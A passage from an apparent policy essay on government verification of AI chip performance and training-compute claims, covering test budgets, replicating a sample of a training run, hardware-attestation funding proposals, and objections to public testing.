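| Rented accelerators | 195,000 GPU-hours at $2 | £300,000 |
| Hardware that nobody rents out | Purchases, and installation of loans | £300,000 |
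| Second laboratory | Repeats one test in ten | £200,000 |

If each engineer works 44 weeks a year and a test takes two weeks, the team can complete 220 tests at an average cost of about £9,100. Salaries cost four times as much as rented chips, so scripts that let an engineer finish a test in one week would help more than cheaper computing. Retesting 20 chips every six months would use more than a third of the budget.

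The £2 million test would cost about 1.3% as much as a £150 million chip purchase, like the one Britain planned. Whether it is worth the money depends on what the government can do with the result. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the chips run 20% slower than the seller promised, and the test would let the government recover 20% of the price. The test is then worth 10% × 20% × £150 million, or £3 million on average. If the chance is one in twenty, the test is worth £1.5 million, which is less than it costs.

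If a government agrees to pay whatever happens, it can't recover any of the money. The contract should therefore specify the test, the required result and who will run the test, and make most of the payment depend on achieving that result.

### Repeating 1% of a training run

The same team could never afford to repeat a large training run in full. The table uses DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, at $2 each:

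| | Full run | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2,788,000 | 27,880 |
| Cost | $5.6 million | $56,000 |
| Time on 2,048 GPUs | 57 days | 13.6 hours |
| Share of the £2 million budget | 214% | 2% |

A real sample would cost more than $56,000, because the team would also pay for the GPUs while it installed the software and looked for faults. Two days of preparation on 2,048 GPUs would add about $197,000.

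The sample would confirm how fast this software trains this model on these chips. If the developer also supplied its training data and saved versions of the model, the team could check the chosen stretches of training using the method Shavit proposes for inspectors. Without the original data, the team could train on other text, but that would test only speed.

Like any short test, the sample wouldn't confirm the total GPU-hours, the cost of failed experiments or the quality of the finished model. If the developer has released the model, anyone can test its quality separately for much less money.

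Re-running many short stretches of training is better than re-running a few long ones. If a tenth of the training record is false, ten random stretches of 82 minutes would include a false one only 65% of the time. Fifty stretches of 16 minutes would almost certainly include one and use about the same amount of computing, although the team would have to load a saved model 50 times.

### What published proposals ask governments to fund

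The most detailed request is for new security hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (Ammann and Dalrymple, 2025) proposes a three-year public research programme, with a budget of around $30 million, to develop a "guarantee processor". This is a small chip beside the accelerator that checks and signs statements about the accelerator's work. A tamper-proof case would enclose both, and would erase secrets and disable the accelerator if anyone broke in.

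The extra chip could certify how much compute a training run used, where the accelerator is, or that a model passed a safety test, without revealing the model. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the odometer, which let used-car sellers prove how far a car had travelled. They want the work to be open so that outsiders can look for weaknesses. They suggest either a DARPA-style programme with competing teams or a single non-profit. The programme would end with a tested prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

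According to the proposal, companies won't build this technology themselves because no company has the right mix of skills and incentives, and much of the benefit goes to the public. That is plausible for a device that several governments could trust, but less convincing for simpler forms of attestation, which NVIDIA already sells. The proposal also depends on chip makers adopting the design, and accelerators already in data centres wouldn't have it. Owners may worry that the case could disable an expensive chip by mistake.

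The Federation of American Scientists memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the US Defense Department add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The money would pay for technical staff, the department's own tests and realistic simulations. The memo also recommends testing systems before the department awards a contract and again after they enter service, and keeping a shared store of results. These recommendations concern AI models, but most would suit hardware too.

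Neither proposal would fund measurements of chip speed. The guarantee processor could support a claim about training compute, but a buyer would still need a benchmark to learn how fast the accelerator serves a model. A measurement team would therefore need separate funding, but it would cost much less than the guarantee processor.

### Objections to public verification

Public tests risk going out of date, because governments take months to sign a contract and the chosen model may be old by then. A contract for staff time, with no fixed list of models, reduces this risk. DARPA accepts applications on a rolling basis, so companies don't have to wait for an annual round. Speed matters less when the team is checking whether a delivery meets its contract, because it has to do that only once.

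The shortage of skilled staff is harder to solve. If suitable engineers cost £300,000 a year instead of £120,000, the salary budget above pays for two people, and the number of tests falls from 220 to 88. Engineers on loan from chip makers would be cheaper but would have a conflict of interest. A team could hire contractors for unusual chips and have its permanent staff check their work. It could also limit itself to a few kinds of test. GAO's experience with the petrol-powered alarm clock suggests that even modest expertise would catch some errors.

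Vendors may also refuse access. A government has the most influence over companies that want to sell to it, and the FAS memo would require vendors to take part in tests of the products they offer. DARPA offers $1 million, but that wouldn't interest a company that spends billions on its own chips. The programme can do little more than list such a company's claims as untested, which is still useful to readers as long as the list doesn't imply that the claims are false.

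Governments may favour their own companies, particularly if they have invested in them. Open data helps, but foreign testers would help more. For example, a German institute certified the record cells in the solar tables made by Longi, a Chinese company. Britain and South Korea could have their laboratories test each other's chips. Both countries want to export, and buyers elsewhere would trust a foreign laboratory's result more than one from the chip maker's own country.

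DARPA's programme has been somewhat open to foreign companies. Of the 11 companies in DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025), six came from Canada, Australia or Britain. DARPA also judges each company against fixed criteria instead of ranking them, so a foreign company can succeed without displacing an American one. But the results go first to US agencies, which wouldn't suit a programme meant to inform everyone.

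Finally, free public results could displace private testing. If a government published a daily benchmark of NVIDIA's and AMD's chips, a firm that sells similar research might lose customers and stop running its own tests. The programme can avoid most of this displacement by leaving out chips that private testers have covered recently, or by paying those testers to add a missing test.

Public rules can also create work for private testers. Energy Star's stricter rules made manufacturers pay independent laboratories for tests that many had previously done without. If governments required independent test results before paying for AI hardware, chip makers would have to buy such tests too, and laboratories would have a reason to hire engineers to run them.
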